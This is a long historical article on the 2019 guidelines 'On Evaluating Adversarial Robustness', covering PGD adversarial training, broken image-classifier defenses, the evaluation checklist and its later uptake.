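# "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness": the 2019 evaluation guidelines and the Madry Lab's part in them

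## Up to 2018: why defenses kept failing, and how Madry's lab tested its own

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is a guide to testing whether a machine learning model withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. Nine researchers from Google Brain, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Tübingen published it in February 2019. By then other researchers had broken most known defenses, often with attacks that the defenders could have run themselves. Two of the nine authors, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry, came from Madry's lab at MIT. The lab's own defense was one of the few to survive outside attack, and the guide draws on how the lab tested it.

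An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. The attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values, often by too little for a person to notice, until the classifier's label changes. A defense is a model or training method meant to resist such attacks.

No classifier could resist every alteration, since an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which is the set of goals, knowledge and capabilities they assume an attacker has when they claim that a defense works.

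- **Goals.** An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label, which is harder to get.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the answers. Without even that access, an attacker can still build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they work on the target, which is a transfer attack.
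- **Capabilities.** These usually come down to a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, measured by a stated distance. The commonest choice is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change made to any single pixel value. With ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, the attacker may move every pixel value by up to eight steps at once.

The attacker's main tool is the gradient. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the image's pixels instead, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

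Suppose an attack like this fools a model on 60 images out of 100. The model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, is then at most 40% and may be far lower. For each of the other 40 images, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack failed to find one, and the result looks the same either way. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Some researchers prove lower bounds mathematically, but in 2018 their methods did not scale to large image collections, so attacks were the only test available for those.

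### Madry's formula and his lab's attack

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defense as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,], \qquad \text{with} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, and S the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. W is the largest loss an attacker can cause by choosing a perturbation δ from S, and E averages W over the data. The defender chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible. If the loss stayed close to zero for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack could fool the network.

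That would be a real guarantee, provided that somebody could find the inner maximum. For a neural network nobody can be sure of having found it, so the team approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
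2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has left the budget, put it back on the edge. This is the projection Π.
5. Repeat from the second step.

FGSM amounts to a single large step of the same kind. Several small steps let the attack follow a loss surface that curves.

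To test whether a better attack could find much worse perturbations than PGD, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The team therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might still exist.

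This leads directly to the defense, adversarial training, in which the trainer replaces each training image with an adversarial example that PGD generates on the spot and updates the weights on that example. The choice of attack matters a great deal. When the team trained with a large budget against FGSM instead, the network learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, as small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

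The team tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network labeled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% after 100 PGD steps from 20 random starts. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, one network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated that network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

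Other researchers had stopped at FGSM. The MIT team pointed out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier can identify.

### An open invitation to break the models

A defender's own attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because defenders have little reason to keep looking once the results are good. The team therefore invited others to attack its model. For the MNIST challenge, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the training code and network architecture but kept the trained weights secret. They also published a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that would let others detect any later substitution. Entrants sent in altered versions of the 10,000 test images, the lab ran them through the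 secret network, and a public leaderboard listed the attacks that lowered accuracy most. The organizers wrote that they hoped researchers proposing future defenses would adopt a similar format, to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

While the weights were secret, entrants could only mount transfer attacks, the best of which reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 92.76%. The test became harder when the lab released the weights on 19 October 2017 and opened a white-box leaderboard soon afterwards. The lab's own first entry, an attack using 100 PGD steps with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Outsiders lowered this to 88.79% by August 2018 and to 88.00% by August 2021. The lab stopped taking entries in May 2022.

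The CIFAR-10 challenge went much the same way. No outside entry made the black-box leaderboard, where the strongest of the lab's own attacks left the model with 63.39% accuracy. After Madry and colleagues released the model's weights on 10 December 2017, outside white-box attacks lowered its accuracy from the lab's figure of 47.04% to 44.71% by the following August. Years of outside effort on MNIST and months on CIFAR-10 lowered the lab's figures by less than three percentage points. This is much better evidence of robustness than a defender's word, though still not proof, and few defenders at the time had anything like it.

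### Nine defenses at one conference

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The nine included the MIT team's defense. They attacked each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

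The term is a special case of gradient masking, a model's failure to give attackers useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues spoke of obfuscated gradients when the defense's design causes the failure, and they found three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defense contains an operation without a usable derivative or is numerically unstable.
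- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defense randomizes the input or the network.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or blow up, because the defense passes the input through a very long chain of computation.

The table gives the accuracy that remained after their attacks. Where a defense was also combined with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone. The ℓ2 distance measures the change across the whole image instead of the largest change to one pixel value.

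| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
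| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None | 47% |

Thermometer encoding shows how the problem arises. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, and between jumps the gradient is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Attackers got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense forwards and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient backwards. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each jump with a ramp. If a defense only cleans up the image and returns something similar, the attacker can compute the gradient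 as if the cleaning step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to an adversarial example.

Attacking a randomized defense takes a different method, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker makes several draws at every step, averages their gradients and moves in the average direction. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced that defense's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero.

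Attacks like these, designed against a specific defense after it has been fully specified, are called adaptive attacks. Several of the defenders had tried to attack their own work. "Thermometer Encoding" introduced a new attack for the purpose and reported 80% accuracy against it after adversarial training. The later adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 30%, less than the MIT team's network achieved without any encoding. The paper's own results had included a warning, since a transfer attack had already reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it.

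The MIT team's network kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the 45.8% reported in the team's own paper. Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claim. They noted that adversarial training was hard to scale up to ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, and that training against ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited protection under other distances. Cascade adversarial training also held up, but its claimed accuracy was much lower, at 16% for a budget where PGD training kept over 70%.

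Anish Athalye, a doctoral student in another group at MIT, wrote this study with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of Berkeley. It was not the work of Madry's lab, although the authors thanked Madry for comments on a draft. EOT came from LabSix, an independent group run by MIT students.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The open question about ImageNet soon had an apparent answer. In March 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scaled PGD training up to ImageNet at Google Brain and added an idea of their own. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. The new method penalizes the network whenever the logits for a clean image x differ from those for its adversarial version x̃:

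$$J(\mathbb{M}, \theta) + \lambda \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(f(x^{(i)};\theta), f(\tilde{x}^{(i)};\theta)\right)$$

J is the ordinary adversarial training loss on a batch M of m images, f gives the logits, L here measures the distance between two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with the pairing against targeted white-box attacks with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. Their version of adversarial training without the pairing reached 3.9%, and the best earlier method reached 1.5%. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

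In July, three MIT researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which tested a model that the Google team had released. They first ran the Google team's own evaluation code, changing only the number of PGD steps, from 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps. It made the model output the wrong label they had chosen 98.6% of the time and reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%.

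Plots of the loss around test images suggested why the extra steps mattered. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but they were still there. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the Google team had departed from the min-max formula by training on targeted adversarial examples, which push the network towards one chosen wrong label and need not be the worst allowed perturbations.

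The Google team acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The reply is partly justified, because the paper describes an InceptionV3 network, whereas the LabSix code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, lists the attacked model as a ResNet-v2-50 for 64-by-64-pixel images. The 0.6% and 27.9% figures therefore come from different networks. Still, nobody outside Google could check the higher figure, and ten steps were too few to support it.

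Later in 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested logit pairing further in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They objected that the MIT trio had tested a single model trained only on clean images, although the Google team mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. They attacked another of the released models, searching over step sizes, step counts and restarts. The model's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 3.6% under 400 steps with 100 restarts. Logit pairing sometimes still gave a modest gain when combined with adversarial training. On the same dataset, it raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% for networks trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether even this gain was real robustness or another effect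 of the distorted loss surface. The field had come to treat a PGD score as the test of a defense, but they concluded that PGD with default settings can mislead.

The trio was only partly connected to Madry's lab. They published their code through LabSix. According to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, Logan Engstrom joined Madry's lab for a project in his third undergraduate year, so he may already have been working there, but Andrew Ilyas arrived only that autumn. Athalye belonged to a different group throughout. He was among the nine people who wrote the guidelines seven months later, as were Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, whose defense the trio had broken.

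## February 2019: what the guidelines recommend, and what came from the lab

The guidelines grew out of advice that Nicholas Carlini gave in 2018. His study of the ICLR defenses, written with Athalye and Wagner, won a best paper award at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The award gave the team a second talk, which Carlini used to explain how to test a defense. He then put the advice on his website. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) wrote that weak evaluations were a problem across the whole field, not only in the papers his team had examined.

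Eight researchers joined Carlini to expand this into a full paper. They listed their names in order of contribution to the text: Carlini, Athalye, Nicolas Papernot, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber, Tsipras, Goodfellow, Madry and Kurakin. The paper reuses several of Carlini's passages almost word for word, including most of the sanity checks, and adds a discussion of threat models, a checklist and advice on randomized defenses. Carlini later put a banner on his web page to tell readers that the page was out of date and direct them to the paper.

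The authors wanted a living document, so they put the source files in a public repository and invited changes. A later revision added more advice on restarting attacks from several random points, citing Mosbach and colleagues' study of logit pairing.

### The lab's part

Neither the paper nor the repository's changelog shows who wrote which passage, so the lab's part is visible only in the research the text draws on. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends starting with PGD, the lab's attack, for ℓ∞ budgets and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner for ℓ2 budgets. It also suggests building transfer attacks on an adversarially trained model like the lab's, because adversarial examples that fool such a model tend to fool others. Carlini had already given that advice on his web page, so it need not have come from Madry or Tsipras.

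A test for defenses meant to make a model robust in general has a clearer link to the lab. The guidelines recommend rotating and shifting the images, and cite a study that Tsipras and Madry wrote with three MIT colleagues. That study, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's size, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. The researchers tried every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in all. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes did not solve the problem, because resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to rotations. Trying every combination requires no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect the result.

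### What a defense claims

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" gives three reasons for studying defenses. Some researchers want to stop real attackers, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, which random testing reveals poorly. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for one deliberately. A third group treats robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities, because a network that outperforms people on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing after small changes to those images. The reason for studying a defense affects how it should be tested. For example, a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

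"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" asks for a precise threat model because nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. The claim that a model is "robust to adversarial examples" is either too vague to refute or trivially false, since an attacker could replace the whole image. One good attack can refute a more precise claim, such as "at least 50% accurate when no pixel value changes by more than eight steps."

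The authors give two common ways to turn robustness into a number. One is the worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here x is an image from the data distribution 𝒳, y its correct label, x′ the altered image, 𝒟 the distance between the two images, f the model and L the loss. This is essentially the quantity that Madry's lab had trained its networks to minimize. The other measure is the average size of the smallest change that succeeds:

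$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,d(x,y)\,], \qquad \text{with} \quad d(x,y) = \min_{x' \in A} \mathcal{D}(x, x')$$

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest image in A, the set of images that count as adversarial for x. For an untargeted attack, A contains every image that the model labels as something other than y. If the smallest successful changes to three images are 2, 6 and 10 steps per pixel value, the second measure is their average, 6. With a budget of 8, the attacker can fool two of the three, so the first measure is 2/3 if the loss counts errors.

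Researchers can estimate ordinary accuracy from a few hundred images, but they can rarely compute either of these measures exactly, because each requires a search over all possible changes. An attack that misses adversarial examples makes the loss look too low and the distance too large, and both errors make the defense seem more robust than it is.

The guidelines also recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender may still keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the model. Random numbers that the model draws anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an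 attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The authors consider limits on the attacker's effort, such as a maximum of 100 iterations, mostly uninteresting, because the defender cannot enforce them and an attacker has little reason to stop at 100. They would be interested in a proof that finding adversarial examples takes a great deal of computation, but they knew of no defense with one.

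Attackers must respect the threat model too. If a defender claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with small ℓ∞ changes may be informative but does not break the defense, because the defender never claimed to stop such changes. Ling and colleagues soon made this mistake with DEEPSEC, a platform they presented in 2019 for comparing attacks and defenses. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that they had tested the MIT lab's defense under other distances, although the lab had designed it only for ℓ∞ changes below 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

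Most defenders state their budgets in ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The nine authors concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats, but they defend it as precise enough for principled work. They add that a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, while a model that withstands those changes may still fail against realistic attacks. The rotation results support the second point. But the first depends on what the realistic attacker can do. Someone who can edit an image file can usually make small ℓp changes, but someone who can only tilt a camera cannot adjust pixels one by one, so a failed ℓp test is weak evidence that this attacker would succeed.

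### Why standard attacks are not enough

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" treats adaptive attacks as the most important part of an evaluation. On his web page, Carlini had explained why with a toy cipher called rot-13, which shifts every letter by 13 places. Anyone can decode it by shifting the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack, but the cipher is no more secure, because the attacker will shift back by 14. Likewise, defenders can stop any fixed attack on a classifier with a change that leaves the classifier just as vulnerable. Carlini counted more than 200 defense papers by then, and well over half already offered defenses that worked against existing attacks, so one more such defense was not an advance.

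Running the latest attacks with default settings has the same weakness. Researchers tuned those settings against earlier defenses, and a new defense may interfere with them, for instance by masking gradients. The authors therefore ask defenders to finish the defense and then try as hard as they can to break it. This involves:

- attacking the whole system, including any step that cleans the image or detects attacks
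- changing the loss if the usual one no longer leads to wrong labels
- finding out why standard attacks fail, and adjusting them or designing new ones
- trying attacks that really differ, since PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, for example, are nearly identical apart from PGD's random start
- using other attacks than the one in training, because the network may have learned to resist only that one.

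DEEPSEC also failed on this point. Ling and colleagues built adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested each defense against them. They described this as a white-box test, but Carlini pointed out that it measures only how well attacks transfer. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective, although most had 0% robustness to the best attacks already known.

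### The checklist

The authors sort their specific advice into three tiers.

| Tier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | Can invalidate any claim of robustness | Vague threat model; no adaptive attack; failed sanity checks; no public code or trained model |
| Common pitfalls | Can hide a weak defense, but do not apply to every kind | No gradient-free attack; too few iterations; one random draw where a randomized defense needs many |
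| Special-case pitfalls | Matter for fewer evaluations | No attack with random noise; no test with parts of the defense removed; new attack never tried on a defense known to be weak |

The guidelines treat missing code as a severe flaw because outsiders need the code to check the result. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as evaluating them.

Most of the sanity checks compare two attacks, the first of which should do at least as well as the second. If the first does worse, the likely cause is a mistake in the attack or a defense that interferes with it.

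Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks, because they can correct their course as the gradient changes. When they don't, the guidelines suggest plotting the loss after each iteration and trying a smaller step. The comparison is also fair only if both attacks are tried on the same images. In Ling and colleagues' results, a single-step attack called LLC appeared stronger than its iterative version, ILLC, with success rates of 39% and 16.3% against the lab's method of adversarial training. But they had tried LLC only on the 134 images, out of 1,000, with which it had already fooled the undefended model. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

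A larger budget should never lower an attack's success rate, since it allows every change that a smaller budget does. In the DEEPSEC results, an attack on MNIST succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is impossible for an attack that works properly.

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends plotting accuracy against the attack's budget, which is the most it may change each pixel, and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because the attacker can swap the image for one from another class. A budget of 0.5 on a 0–1 scale is enough to turn every image into the same solid gray. The classifier has to give that gray image a single label, which is right for one image in ten if there are ten equally common classes. If a defender measures 30% accuracy at this budget, the attack has failed to find adversarial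 examples that must exist.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated the unlimited-budget test. They found that an attack can fail it by getting stuck in a flat region of the loss, and that changing the loss may help.

White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, but they did not in the thermometer encoding paper's own results. Checking this usually means comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not. Some gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient from the model's scores. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label and need many more queries. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on images where a gradient-based attack fails, the defense is probably masking its gradients. If the gradient-based attack does better, that is weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound, because randomized models often defeat gradient-free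 attacks too.

The lab's work on rotations shows that a gradient-based attack is not always the strongest white-box attack. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying every combination of rotation and shift worked much better than following the gradient, even on networks with no defense. The loss has many small peaks as the image turns and moves, and a gradient-based attack stops at whichever one it reaches first. The principle still holds, because a white-box attacker can also try every combination.

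Finally, doubling the number of iterations should not make an attack noticeably more successful. If it does, the attack had not converged. Carlini's web page had recommended 1,000 iterations as a safe starting point, but no fixed number suits every defense. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ε = 8 and a step size of 1, the authors expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, and one defense had required a million white-box iterations. Doubling the iterations would probably have shown that adversarial logit pairing had been tested too weakly, since extra steps lowered its accuracy sharply. The later revision recommends watching the loss as well, because it can keep moving in the attacker's favor after the success rate has leveled off.

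An error in the software can undermine even a long attack. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the attack's last image, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. The guidelines point readers to two of the four, CleverHans and Foolbox. No item on the checklist is aimed at this error.

### Combining attacks image by image

Even correct attacks can give a misleading result if researchers combine them badly. Suppose a defender tests a model on four images with two attacks. In the table, 1 means the model still gives the correct label and 0 means the attack fooled it.

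| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Better attack for each image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so a defender who reports the stronger attack will report 50%. But a real attacker can use A on the first two images and B on the others, and the model then gets nothing right. The authors therefore recommend this calculation:

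$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a(x)), \quad \text{not} \quad \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}} f(a(x))$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of test images, 𝒜 the set of attacks, and f(a(x)) the 1 or 0 in the table. The recommended version takes the worst result for each image and averages these results. The authors call the average an attack success rate, but the formula makes sense only if f measures accuracy, since taking the minimum of a success rate would pick the least effective attack. They note that in practice the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure. The calculation also ranks two defenses when one does better against attack A and the other against attack B.

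Averaging over attacks is worse than choosing a single one. If the defender in the example added a third attack that never fooled the model, average accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%, but the model would be no safer. Ling and colleagues ranked defenses by this kind of average, which put a weaker form of adversarial training ahead of the lab's on CIFAR-10. Carlini noted, however, that earlier attacks had already shown the weaker form to be less accurate under every distance.

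### A warning about the list

An attack can pass all these comparisons and still miss adversarial examples. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) called such checks passive because they detect only signs that something has gone badly wrong. Two of the study's four researchers, Brendel and Carlini, had also worked on the guidelines.

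Their alternative resembles the last-tier checklist item of building a deliberately broken model and confirming that a new attack defeats it. They kept most of the defended network but retrained its last layer so that every tested image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. Then they ran the defender's original attack on the altered network. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Earlier attacks had broken nine of those 11 defenses, and the team broke the other two.

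The nine authors included each item on their checklist because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw, and they expected other flaws to become common later. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly, and the authors described the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The defense from Madry's lab was among the strongest then known even though it did not satisfy every item, and a useless defense could satisfy them all.

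## 2019 and 2020: uptake by authors and reviewers, and thirteen more broken defenses

At least one group of researchers answered the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* item by item. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a variant of adversarial training in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* and included their answers in an appendix. Their method trains a second network to generate the perturbations that PGD would otherwise compute, which cuts training time by 39% or 53%, depending on the version. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no special component that might mask gradients. The researchers wrote that they had shown their evaluation to be trustworthy "by verifying all items listed" in the guidelines, but several of their answers do not satisfy them.

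| Checklist item | Answer in the appendix | Does it meet the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise threat model | No detector, no denoiser, no masked gradients | No. This describes the defense, not the attacker, although the main text does give a white-box setting and a budget of 0.031 |
| Adaptive attacks | PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the attack network from training | Barely. The first two are standard, and the third did less damage than 100 PGD steps |
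| Public code and trained models | None | No. A footnote promises the code after acceptance |
| Gradient-free and hard-label attacks | 100,000 random perturbations per image, and transfer attacks | In part. No attack uses the model's answers to guide its search |
| Converged attacks | A plot of accuracy against the number of steps | Doubtful. One network's accuracy fell from 51.17% with 20 steps to 47.72% with 100, the longest run in the results tables |
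| Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows | A plot for budgets up to 1 | Yes |

The guidelines also recommend starting attacks from several random points. Jiang and colleagues began each PGD attack within 0.0001 of the original image, about a 300th of the budget, so repeated runs would have started from almost the same place. A second version of their method, combined with a different training scheme, kept 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 PGD steps, over 30 percentage points more than the Madry lab's network. The checklist asks authors to explain important differences from earlier results, but the appendix does not discuss this gap.

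The defense may still work, since adversarial training usually gives some robustness. But the appendix shows that authors can answer most of a checklist without following it.

There is even less evidence that reviewers used the guidelines. Web searches for reviews on OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes them, and on NeurIPS's own pages found only one that cites the paper. That reviewer cited the guidelines to question how much a study of attacks added. Other reviewers may have followed the advice without citing it, or in reviews that the searches missed, so this one review cannot show how often reviewers applied the checklist to defenses.

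### The living document

The nine authors promised to update the checklist periodically. The changelog in their repository has only two entries, one for the first version and another two days later for a note on author order. Both are dated February 2018, apparently a mistake for 2019.

The authors revised the text after that. In the version of 18 February 2019, the check that an attack had converged was in the second tier. The later text also lists too few iterations and too few random restarts among the severe flaws. It suggests doubling the restarts, for example from 10 to 20, to see whether the result changes. It also adds a passage on limits to an attacker's computing effort.

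Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) cites a version of the guidelines dated 14 May 2019, so at least some of these changes probably date from that spring. The changelog lists no later update, although its authors had expected the most common flaws to change over time.

### More adaptive attacks, for uncertain reasons

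Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses that authors tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Authors had also become more willing to share code. When Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), seven of the ten teams did not release their code, even on request. All thirteen teams whose defenses were examined in the 2020 study had published their code or supplied it when asked.

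Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Madry credited "recent community efforts and guidelines" with improving evaluations, but all except Tramèr had helped write the 2019 guidelines. The timing also does not show that the guidelines caused the rise, because the share had already reached a third before they appeared. Defenders had received similar advice since 2017, when Carlini and Wagner told them to show that an attacker who knows about a detector cannot evade it. Carlini repeated such advice in his 2018 talk and on his web page. A study that won a best paper award had also defeated most of the ICLR 2018 defenses, which may have persuaded more authors than any checklist did.

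The three figures also come from small and different samples: ten detection methods, nine defenses from one conference, and thirteen defenses chosen for variety. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted three papers with no attempt at an adaptive attack, so "nearly all" meant ten of the thirteen. The guidelines may well have helped, but nobody has compared authors who used them with authors who did not.

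### Thirteen defenses

Carlini had expected the thirteen defenses to show that the field had "undeniably" improved. He, Florian Tramèr of Stanford, Brendel and Madry spent two months attacking them. They chose defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, each illustrating a different idea. They reported on every defense they had initially picked, so they did not leave out any that survived. But the sample was not random, so the results don't give a failure rate for all defenses of the period.

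The team tested each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen. They read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about how the defense might fail, and tried attacks until one worked. They also described attempts that failed, because earlier studies had usually shown only the final attack. They suspected this omission had led defenders to reuse old adaptive attacks without changing them to suit the new defense.

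All thirteen defenses were weaker than their authors had reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The team contacted every group of authors. One did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. The table gives five of the results. The Fourier defense was tested on MNIST and the others on CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Defense | Under earlier attacks | Under the 2020 attacks |
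|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% accuracy | Under 0.5% accuracy |
| "The Odds are Odd" (a detector) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Fooled by changing 14.8 pixels (median) |

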